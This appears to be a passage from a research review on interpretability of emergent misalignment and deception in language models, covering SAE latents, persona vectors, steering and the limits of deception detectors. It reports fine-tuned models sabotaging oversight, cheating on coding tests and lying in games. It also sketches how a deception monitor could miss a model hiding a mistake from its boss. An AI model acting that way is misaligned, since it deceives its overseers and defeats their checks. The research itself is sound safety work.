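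The fine-tuned models also differed from one another. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by any single latent.

The latents explain some of these differences. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the "sarcasm in fiction" latent was more active in them. Steering with this latent also produces satirical answers more readily than steering with the others. Wang and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and say they have a limited understanding of how latents relate to behavior.

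Cheating on coding tests involved another set of latents. When the team repeated its search on the model that cheated, the latent that most increased sabotage of oversight responded to descriptions of crimes. A "deception" latent was second best at making GPT-4o confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering with the toxic persona latent did not increase this kind of deception.

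Fine-tuning also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour looked at the latents whose activation had fallen the most. The latent with the largest drop activates most strongly at the marker that opens each assistant turn, and it seems to represent ChatGPT's usual persona. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent.

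However, steering against many of these weakened latents did little to make ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. Dupré la Tour concludes that the misaligned personas drive the bad behavior and that the assistant features protect against it. This explanation is still short, but it has two parts, and the first involves several personas.

### The same search in smaller models

Vetter and colleagues ran a similar search on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to safety or to misalignment, such as manipulation or sarcasm. Steering along 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned.

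The strongest feature, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the same model on bad data never raised the rate of misaligned answers above 35 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the strongest single feature reached 16 percent, less than any of the three fine-tuned versions (21 to 27 percent).

As a control, the team steered each model along 50 features chosen at random from the 200 that had increased most after fine-tuning. These almost never produced coherent misalignment. Their average best rate was between 0.06 and 0.20 percent in the three models with reported figures, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the features the team had picked by description. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what a feature represents and that steering in an arbitrary direction is not enough. But the averages for the picked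 features are still low, because most of those features had little effect either.

In Gemma 2 9B, different features were most effective at inducing misalignment and at reversing it. The feature that best induced misalignment concerned rigid moral views about gender, and subtracting it did not reliably realign the fine-tuned models. Subtracting another feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced the misalignment rate to about 1 percent. If one persona were responsible for all misalignment, the same feature should have been most effective in both tests.

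### One direction for several models

Evidence for simplicity also comes from fine-tuning itself. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to a model that still causes emergent misalignment. They used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a second matrix of low rank. At rank 1, the added matrix is the product of two vectors, $b a^\top$, so the output for an input $x$ becomes

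$$(W + b a^\top)\,x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to each input, and the adapter can change the output only along the direction $b$. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, training adjusts 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Across their experiments, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while staying 99 percent coherent.

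This shows that a very simple change can trigger the behavior, but the behavior could still be complicated, because the later layers can turn a push along $b$ into many different changes.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a misalignment direction in one fine-tuned model by subtracting one average activation from another. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Projecting it out made several fine-tuned models more aligned, including ones trained on other data. But they also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment, and in a model with several rank-1 adapters, some adapters seemed to specialize in particular kinds.

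Drake and Eberstadt point out that all the models in that test came from the same parent, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In their own test, the misalignment direction from one model did not transfer to another. They took a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B model that gave misaligned answers 21.4 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Projecting out the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 9.8 percent, but projecting out a random direction or the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not change it.

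The two results may be compatible, because Soligo and colleagues' models had all learned from harmful advice, and insecure code is a different kind of data. Wang and colleagues also found that their insecure-code model had the most unusual pattern of misbehavior. Haseeb and Tahir have since asked whether models trained on different data also use the same attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Nadaf extracted a subspace for the persona instead of a single direction.

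### Persona vectors

Soligo and colleagues needed a misaligned model to find their direction. Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a trait instead, such as evil, sycophancy (flattering the user) or hallucination (making things up). They prompt an ordinary model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract one average activation from the other to get a persona vector.

If personas come from pre-training, persona vectors should exist well before a model becomes a chatbot, and they do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at successive points in the pre-training of OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B. Even vectors from very early in pre-training could steer the finished chat version of Apertus-8B.

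Chen and colleagues also use the vectors to predict which training data will change a trait, by measuring how far the data lie along the vector. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that a persona vector can miss some of what fine-tuning does. They built one using Chen and colleagues' procedure and checked whether fine-tuning on insecure code had changed the weights along it. LoRA's changes were 3.7 times as large as expected by chance along the direction taken from misaligned models. They were at most 1.5 times as large along the persona vector, and training on secure code gave similar figures.

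Adding the same persona vector to ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still raised misalignment to 11.5 percent, even though the vector was made without using a misaligned model. But projecting it out of the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment without ruining the answers. A direction can evidently be enough to cause a behavior without being the one that a misaligned model relies on.

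### Why pushing a trait away can backfire

Chen and colleagues use persona vectors to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model toward an unwanted trait. Their method, preventative steering, adds the trait's vector during training and removes it when the model goes into use. The bad training data push the model toward the trait, but the added vector already moves it that way, so there is less pressure on the weights to change. More obvious approaches would be to penalize movement along the vector or subtract the vector during training.

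The same reasoning explains why the obvious methods can fail. A penalty doesn't remove the pressure, so training may use another direction that has the same effect. This would fit Ustaomeroglu and Qu's finding that misalignment can return when training with a penalty continues long enough. Subtracting the vector adds to the pressure, because the weights have to compensate for the subtraction as well as fit the data.

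Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering away from random directions had no such effect. They think the persona is only one part of how the model learns to give bad medical advice, so removing it doesn't remove the problem. They expect removal to work better for insecure code, where they think the persona is a shortcut. They cite Casademunt and colleagues, who projected out selected directions while training a coding model on insecure code and cut misalignment roughly tenfold.

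Preventative steering also does less damage than subtracting the vector from a finished model. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on them rose from 6 to 93 percent, but it hallucinated more. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector afterward reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent, while preventative steering left it at 79 percent and hardly affected general knowledge.

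### How the evidence fares on the five tests

The evidence is strongest on *effect per component*. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to choose features and to measure their effects, which probably inflates the numbers somewhat. But that inflation can't explain why one feature makes 62 percent of answers misaligned when random features barely reach 0.2 percent.

*Transfer* looks good among models with the same parent and similar training data, but doubtful beyond that. Wang and colleagues describe their study as "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what the misbehavior was and had prompts that brought it out. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so misalignment was probably among the largest changes inside the model.

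*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment with a single adapter, but the results depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared when the good and bad examples had similar lengths. Wang and colleagues had also found that 35 short training steps on secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o, and it would be worth checking whether example length played any part in that result.

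The experiments test *mediation* both by adding a feature and by taking it away. Steering against a feature is weaker evidence than it looks, because strong enough steering can cancel a behavior that has some other cause. For example, boosting the assistant latent removes misalignment, even though a lack of it does little to create misalignment. Projecting a feature out is a cleaner test, and in Drake and Eberstadt's model it left nearly half the misalignment in place.

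The *count of components* is still unknown. These studies show that one feature can be enough to switch on misalignment, but not how many features are active when a fine-tuned model misbehaves without intervention, or how many earlier components drive those features.

This research has neglected *selectivity* more than any other test. Most experiments check that answers remain coherent, and some check general knowledge, but a model can pass both checks and still have changed in other ways. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such changes in three models. They fine-tuned each one on data that encourages hallucination while adding the hallucination vector, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

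In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest steering cut the attack success rate on one safety benchmark from 72.3 to 4.4 percent. The hallucination score, which the vector was supposed to lower, was still 77 percent. The other two models showed the same pattern, which could not be detected from coherence or general knowledge.

The side effect happened to be welcome, but it may not come entirely from the vector. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so the steering may have mostly prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller, mixed effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the success rate of attacks from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

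## The case that internal features are just as entangled

Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" latent responds to toxic speech, and steering GPT-4o with it makes the model answer like a villain. Skeptics can accept both findings and still doubt that GPT-4o computes with that latent. Researchers can get readable latents even from untrained networks, and pushing activations along a direction can change behavior whether or not the model normally uses that direction. On this view, the computation behind malice or deception may be as spread out as the behavior, and the latent looks simple partly because of the tool used to find it. Deception may also not be the kind of thing that a single unit could represent.

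### Deception as a relation

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, with or without a lie. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that jokes, fiction, role play and plain mistakes all involve false statements that aren't lies. An athlete's feint deceives without any statement. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, what the sentence asserts and the setting, so the same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and true in another.

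A little algebra shows why this is awkward for a single direction. Suppose a model stores its belief about a claim as $b = 1$ (true) or $b = -1$ (false), and stores what it is about to assert as $a = 1$ or $a = -1$. It lies when $a$ and $b$ differ. A linear probe on these two numbers computes

$$\text{score} = w_1 a + w_2 b + c.$$

The scores of the two possible lies, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two honest answers, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. So no choice of weights can make both lies score higher than both honest answers. But a probe for lying would work perfectly if the model computed the product $ab$ and stored it along a direction of its own. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of lie to another.

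The essay *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* uses "simple correspondence" for the convenient case in which one variable inside the network matches one mental state, such as the direction that reliably makes a model refuse a request. But a mental state could also break down into several simpler ones, or the network could hold several overlapping versions of it. There might also be no matching variable at all. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves knows, in a sense, that one move is better than another, but the essay argues that this knowledge belongs to the search as a whole.

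Strategic deception is plausibly one of the inconvenient cases. According to the essay, it requires an understanding of the world, oneself and the other person, along with long-term goals and a way to hide one's reasoning. Unlike a strategic deceiver, which would say something different if its circumstances changed, a model trained to repeat one falsehood needs none of this.

A commenter replied that the essay dismisses useful methods because they are imperfect. The commenter argued that interpretability tools have already caught some models representing one thing and saying another, and that any narrowing down is useful, even to half of the network. A co-author conceded that the correspondence might turn out to be simple for deception, and that a probe trained on labeled examples might work even if nobody settles whether it is. That is a large concession for practical purposes. The skeptics'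 remaining claim, that nobody should *assume* a deception direction exists, seems right.

Even a feature that tracked concealment perfectly might be the wrong thing to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One makes a model hide from regulators its ability to write malware, another makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and a third makes it decline to diagnose sharp chest pain and tell the user to get emergency care. A developer would want to remove only the first, but a feature for withholding information could be active in all three.

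### One concept, many features

These arguments would matter less if researchers could cleanly isolate simpler concepts, but the evidence that they can is mixed. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside a real model, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates sentences whose concepts are known (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025). Each of its 382,459 training sentences has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The team trained several types of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

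They first asked whether each feature responds to a single concept. Let $R_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s predictive value that concerns concept $j$. The feature's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij}.$$

If the logarithm's base is the number of concepts, the score runs from 0 to 1. A feature that helps predict only tense has one share of 1 and the rest 0, so $D_i = 1$. A feature that is equally useful for all four concepts has four shares of $\tfrac14$, and $D_i = 1 + 4 \times \tfrac14 \times (-1) = 0$. A similar score, completeness, measures whether each concept depends on a single feature.

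Most features responded to one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). When the team limited how many features a probe could use, its accuracy generally kept improving until it had about ten. Someone who looks at the features one by one would see that most respond to one concept, but might not notice that each captures only part of the concept it is labeled with.

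Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they chose the feature that mattered most and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the final layer measured what happened to everything else. The team's selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the side effects:

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_i \log p(z_j)|}.$$

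Here $z_i$ is the target value, $\Delta_i$ is the change caused by steering its feature, and the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, SAE type and training data, and 0.62 in the twelfth. At a score of 0.30, the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect, but the sum covers seven to nine values, so a typical side effect is about 0.4 times as large as the intended one. That is still a lot for concepts as unrelated as tense and sentiment. The best single features did much better, with scores from 0.61 to 2.74, so some values can be steered with relatively small side effects.

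The side effects were at least predictable, because steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction). To use invented numbers, if steering toward "science" raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5 and steering toward "past tense" raises them by 0.3, steering toward both would raise them by about 0.8. The two features don't interfere with each other, yet each affects an unrelated concept. Researchers therefore have to measure a direction's effects on other behaviors to establish that it is selective, because showing that it doesn't overlap with other directions isn't enough.

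This was a small test on small models, and five times the training maximum is a strong setting, though the team also tried other strengths. But the concepts were about as easy as they could be, and the side effects looked similar whether the training sentences kept the concepts separate or strongly correlated two of them. If steering toward "science" shifts sentiment, steering against a toxic persona could easily shift a model's humor or frankness.

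A different kind of steering experiment gave a clearer result. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified SAE features for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model became far more exploitative and callous in new scenarios, while its ability to understand other people's feelings stayed intact and its strategic deception did not change. This is good evidence of selectivity, since one kind of antisocial behavior changed without the other. But amplifying a feature for Machiavellianism had no effect on deceit, which most people would expect that trait to include.

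### Readable latents from random parts

People usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how readable its latents are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether an SAE that scores well on these measures has found the right units in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four popular types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

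When all the features were equally common, three of the four types captured about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true features. One of these types recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. It keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, which seems to leave less room for wrong solutions.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE now captured 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. SAEs could therefore miss a model's representation of deception if it is rarely active in the ordinary text that researchers use to train them.

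Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there the team compared trained SAEs with deliberately crippled ones. In one version, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to, were random and fixed. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

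| Measure | Crippled SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $u$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training determines $u$, so the direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to whatever an ordinary SAE would have learned. The other two baselines train half of the SAE normally. The experiment shows that the usual scores, including the causal test of editing, can't distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one. Because all three baselines involve some training, it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

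*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced latents about as readable as those from trained transformers. A random transformer has learned no concepts, so the readable patterns must come from the text or from the architecture.

SAEs have also been disappointing in practice. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results, which Korznikov and colleagues cite as evidence that SAEs underperform in applications. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs generally did worse in recent benchmarks than simple probes and differences between averages.

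None of this explains away the persona results. Vetter and colleagues' strongest feature had a far larger effect than their randomly chosen ones, so it must have some connection to misalignment. But the random baselines make it harder to claim that such a feature is one of the model's own units.

### A cluster in the data

A direction can have a real connection to deception even if the model doesn't compute with it. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* explains how this could happen. An SAE is trained to compress activations from some dataset, while the language model was trained to predict text, so the units that best compress the activations may not be the ones the model uses to predict text. If someone trained a model on text without Wikipedia, then trained an SAE on its activations for Wikipedia articles, the SAE would probably contain a latent for Wikipedia's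 citation style, even though learning one would not have helped the model predict its training text.

The post's other example is a hypothetical SAE trained on a model that plays the strategy games Risk and Civilization. One of its latents is active when players deceive each other, and people label it "strategic deception". But the model might have no such feature. It might use a representation of power relations, along with some others, and the deceptive moments in these games might happen to lie close together in activation space.

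The SAE's training objective could produce such a latent. Suppose the model uses two directions, power relations $(1, 0)$ and negotiation $(0, 1)$, and deception in Risk activates both, giving $(1, 1)$. An SAE could reconstruct this with one latent for each direction, both with a value of 1. The penalty on the size of these values would be $1 + 1 = 2$. It could also use a single latent along the diagonal, $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a value of 1.41. Training favors the diagonal latent because the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is only 1.41.

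Now suppose the model hides a mistake from its boss. Power relations matter but there is no negotiation, so the activation is $(1, 0)$. The reading along the diagonal is 0.71, half of what it was in the game, and an alarm with a threshold of 1 does not go off. A monitor on the power direction would read 1 in both cases and catch them, but it would also read 1 for an honest essay about kings and their vassals. Neither direction is a good deception detector in this example, so the SAE's choice of units is only part of the problem.

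Steering wouldn't expose the mistake either. Pushing along the diagonal strengthens power relations and negotiation together, so it could well make the model more deceptive in Risk. The latent would then have a real causal effect on deception in that game.

The post presents this as a worry and its example as hypothetical. It suggests testing whether someone given five real SAE features and five invented ones can tell which are real from the model's weights, without the dataset. If the model computes with a direction, its weights should act on that direction differently from an arbitrary one. The post accepts the use of SAE latents as handy descriptions and disputes only the claim that they are the model's own units.

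Wang and colleagues' latents are less exposed to this problem than the imaginary latent from Risk. They trained the dictionary on the base model, and its latents still tracked changes in the chat models they fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. A purely accidental cluster would be unlikely to do that. But villains' dialogue probably forms a cluster in ordinary text too, and the model could be producing that dialogue from several more basic parts.

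### Lying about being a Snail

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for deception features in models that were saying false things. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which one player secretly leads the fascists. Each model received an invented transcript of the first rounds, in which it was the secret leader and the other players demanded to know its side. A rule forbade lying, but nobody enforced it. All 38 models lied at least once. The team also ran non-political versions, including one about Snails and Slugs.

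They then examined SAE latents whose automatic labels mentioned deception. In Google's Gemma model, latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent labeled for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they tried turning more than 100 deception-related features down, and some of them up, but the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. When they turned down a feature for bananas as a control, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

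The banana test shows that the steering tool worked for a topic, but lying is a behavior. A language model probably chose the label "deception and betrayal" after reading passages about betrayal. A player who says "I am a Snail" isn't discussing deception, so it isn't surprising that a latent for that subject stays inactive. Steering a behavior, such as refusing a request, would have been a better control.

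It is also doubtful that the models were really lying. Bluffing is part of playing Secret Hitler, and Williams and colleagues list role play among the ways to say something false without lying. A latent that responded only to real lies might therefore be expected to stay inactive here. The experiment does give good evidence of what the model believes, since the transcript states its role.

The small number of trials is a bigger weakness, since some models played only twice, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The researchers also steered features mostly one at a time, which would miss a mechanism in which other features take over when one is suppressed. The study is decent evidence against trusting automatic labels but only weak evidence that no deception feature exists.

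In a second experiment, the team gave a version of Llama 70B 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Average SAE activations clearly separated the responses that made the trade from those that refused, even without labels. The team reads this as a sign that the SAE captured something about ethical decisions. But the four latents they list as most informative concern quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Responses that make a trade contain more text about trades, and the latents may have detected only that difference.

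*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small analysis of a model organism from Anthropic, found 43 latents whose activity differs between responses that hide the model's trained behavior and responses that admit it. The analysis has a similar gap because it includes no interventions, so all 43 could be markers rather than causes.

### Keeping a secret word

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) got much stronger effects in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, using ready-made transcoders for the small model Qwen3-4B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer drive features in later ones.

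They gave the model a secret word, such as "xhf2l1jk", told it that the word had to stay hidden, and then asked for the word. They counted a response as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. Starting from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "private", they followed the connections forward and noted every feature related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They listed a feature if steering it flipped a response, either from revealing the word to hiding it or the reverse. The list grew to 112 features.

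Ten of these features appeared in 55 to 95 percent of the prompts. Turning all ten down made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it. Turning down just two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the same effect, so the behavior involves many features but two are enough to control it. The count of 112 probably includes near-duplicates, because each layer has its own transcoder and the same concept can appear in several layers.

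Turning up the features for secrecy made the model hide the word in 21 percent of the cases in which it would have revealed it. But it also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases in which it was already hiding it, which would not happen if the features really controlled concealment. The steering was very strong and may simply have disrupted the model. It added or subtracted five times each feature's activation, so "turning down" a feature meant setting it to minus four times its original value.

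The controls don't settle the matter. Lim and colleagues compared their best pair with the 28 possible pairs of the other eight common features, which also made the model reveal the word 45.8 percent of the time on average. All of these features came from the list of features that had already flipped some response. The comparison shows that some listed features have stronger effects than others, but it included no pairs of unrelated features, so it can't show how often any strong push would make the model reveal the word. The team also tested the features on the same 100 prompts they had used to find the most common ones, so the results may overstate the features' effects, a problem known as the winner's curse.

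Above all, a model that keeps a secret because it was told to is following instructions. Turning down "secrets/confidentiality" may have made Qwen lose track of the instruction, as if the line had been deleted from the prompt. This is a useful way to control confidentiality, but we can infer little from it about a model that deceives its users for its own reasons.

### Is the dictionary to blame?

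Much of this evidence could reflect flaws in the SAEs' dictionaries rather than entanglement in the models. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had clean features by design, and three of the four SAE types still missed nearly all of them. Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that every SAE design assumes a particular structure for concepts and tends to miss concepts with a different one. In Mueller and colleagues' study, each ordinary probe predicted its own concept accurately and the other concepts only at chance. So a method with labels could separate tense from sentiment in both models, even though steering with single SAE features mixed them up.

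Some researchers want to drop the dictionary and study the model's own neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. Most of the field gave up on this years ago because each neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was largely a misreading. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that appear to detect unrelated things make sense once we know how they developed. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a single job.

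In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others at the company Goodfire later set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Using short descriptions of neurons, they could also distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

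In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so the fact is distributed but still readable.

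This last result matters most for deception. If recalling one simple fact takes many neurons, deceiving someone probably takes at least as many. Clean neurons would make it easier to work out how the parts fit together, but there would still be many parts.

Even a clean neuron may not distinguish a lie from the truth. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one meaning, whatever the subject. A neuron that promoted the word "Snail" would presumably do so for both an honest Snail and a lying Slug. The two cases would differ in how the neuron's activity relates to the model's representation of its own role, which a description of the neuron alone would leave out.

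The reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) notes that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate bad behavior in situations nobody had planned for. Distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random text is a much easier test. Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), repeated the Goodfire measurement on 23 open models. With the rise in error held at 2.9 percent, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (21.5 percent in the largest Gemma 3 model, 37.9 percent in the smallest). But because the largest model is so much bigger, it still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. By this count, models become more complicated as they grow, even if every neuron stays readable.

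Work on neurons provides one good argument for the other side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do and to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, though the neurons were worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples at detecting harmful text. Nobody trained the neurons to be readable or to compress a dataset, so the objection that a dictionary's units are artifacts of its training does not apply to them.

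## How many components carry emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues' ten latents make emergent misalignment look simple, while the many neurons behind a single fact suggest that it is complicated. Judging whether a model's internals are simpler than its behavior also requires a count for the behavior. If tips on robbery, praise for dictators and false facts rise and fall together across models, a single number could describe most of the behavior.

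### Counting without a cutoff

Any list of components has a long tail of tiny ones, so a plain count depends on where the researcher stops. The participation ratio avoids a cutoff by giving large components more weight. For $k$ components with strengths $e_1, \dots, e_k$, it is the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

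Eight components of strength 1 give a ratio of $8^2/8 = 8$. If one component has strength 7 and the other seven have strength 1, the ratio is $14^2/(49 + 7) = 3.5$. If only one component has any strength, the ratio is 1. The ratio can never exceed the number of components the researcher included.

### Eight behaviors in fewer than two dimensions

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the participation ratio to count dimensions of behavior. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores a model separately on hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, for a total of 104, and left out any test question on the same subject as the training data.

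For each behavior, they measured how far fine-tuning raised the misaligned rate, as a share of how far it could have risen:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A rise from 60 to 80 percent gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Control models, almost all trained on the same prompts with good answers, averaged −0.023.

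The participation ratio of the eight behaviors was 1.63. When the team shuffled the behavior labels, which destroys any real relationship between behaviors, the ratio was 7.38. One component explained 77.5 percent of the variance and raised all eight behaviors together. The second explained 9.8 percent and consisted mostly of deception. The third explained 4.1 percent and consisted mostly of help with CBRN weapons. By this measure, a model that becomes more abusive usually also becomes more sycophantic and more hostile to humans.

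The figure of 1.63 probably makes the behavior look simpler than it is. Before calculating it, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile to study how behaviors vary together within a dataset. But this also removes any difference between the mix of misbehavior caused by, say, insecure code and the mix caused by bad legal advice. Most of the remaining variation is between models, which ranged from almost immune to severely affected. That range alone would produce a large first component.

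The differences between profiles are easier to see in models that score about the same on the usual test. The team found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the eight standard questions. In the median pair, the largest gap between the two models on any behavior was 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on wrong mathematics both gave a misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, but the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

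A single rate describes fairly well how misaligned a model is, but it often doesn't capture what kind of misalignment the model has. Across all 104 models, it left 40.5 percent of the variance in the profiles unexplained.

### Finding a persona before fine-tuning

On the inside, the most thorough attempt to find a small shared structure is Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Unlike Soligo and colleagues, who took their shared direction from a misaligned model, Nadaf looked for the structure in the ordinary model, before any fine-tuning on bad data:

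1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious.
3. Subtracting the average activations of the second reading from those of the first gives a difference vector.

The answer is the same in both readings, token for token, so the difference between them cannot reflect the answer's subject or rudeness. Ordinary difference vectors can reflect these properties because they compare two different texts. The two system prompts still differ in wording and length.

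Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and took the differences at 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors per domain. Nadaf defined each domain's persona subspace as the span of the four directions that best captured its vectors. The number four was fixed before the experiment to give all the subspaces the same rank, so it is not a result of the experiment.

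To compare two subspaces, Nadaf pairs up their directions as closely as possible and averages the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

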